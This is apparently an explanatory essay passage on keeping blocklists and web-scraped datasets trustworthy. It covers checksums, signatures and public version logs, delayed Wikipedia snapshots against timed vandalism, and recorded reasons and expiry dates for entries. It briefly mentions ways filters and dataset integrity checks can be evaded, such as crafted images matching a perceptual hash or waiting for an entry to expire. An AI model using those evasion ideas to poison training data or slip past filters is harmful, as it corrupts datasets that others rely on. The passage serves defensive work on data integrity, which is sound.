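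A frozen copy of a list also keeps its old mistakes. The British providers would have kept blocking Wikipedia's article if they had frozen the list on 5 December 2008. An operator who freezes a list therefore needs a routine for reviewing changes and moving to a newer version.

A checksum ensures that the file is the one somebody reviewed. The reviewer records the list's cryptographic hash, and the software rejects any download with a different hash. This takes almost no effort for a list of words.

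Hash checking works less well for pictures. Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset that originally had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online. Only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, since many websites had resized or re-encoded their pictures for harmless reasons. Strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million to keep out a few bad images. A perceptual hash would accept resized copies, but an attacker could craft a different image to match it.

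After the researchers' warning, the publishers of six datasets added cryptographic hashes. Publishing hashes isn't enough, though, because download programs can ignore them, as nearly all did for two older collections of celebrity faces.

### Signatures and a waiting period

Signed updates like prompt-shield's would keep out someone who had taken over a download address, but they wouldn't have stopped the Internet Watch Foundation from adding Wikipedia to its own blocklist. Shutterstock doesn't mention signatures in the introduction to its list. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding a public log of every version, so that a publisher, or someone who has broken into the publisher's systems, can't secretly give different users different data.

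A delay helps against edits that somebody will soon undo. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. Giving editors a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism they catch from 50% to 90%. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would instead protect about 89.5% of them. With either change, quiet articles and small language editions would still be more exposed than others, because fewer people watch them.

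A blocklist operator could hold new entries in the same way, but if an entry is for a site spreading malware, a day's delay leaves users exposed to it.

### Reasons and expiry dates

A blocklist entry is much easier to correct when the list records why it was added. If Shutterstock's list had noted that "sex" was there to keep the word out of search suggestions, the builders of C4 would have had a good reason to drop it from their filter. The list contains only the words. Its GitHub history can show who added a word and when, sometimes with a comment, but a program that copies the file doesn't get that history. UT1 is slightly better because it sorts its entries into categories, which show what kind of site each address is supposed to be, but it doesn't record what anyone saw there.

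The Internet Watch Foundation had made a judgment about a specific picture, so it could reconsider that judgment when Wikipedia's operator objected. Some providers showed readers an ordinary "page not found" error instead of explaining the block, so it looked like a technical fault.

Neither Shutterstock's list nor UT1 has documented expiry dates for its entries. Such dates would have been particularly useful in the advertisers' keyword lists, where a 30-day limit on "coronavirus" would have forced someone to review the entry as the word spread through the news. They would also suit web addresses, because domains change owners. Slurs need reviewing much less often. Expiry should trigger a review rather than automatic deletion, because otherwise anyone who wanted to get something past the filter could wait for the entry to expire.
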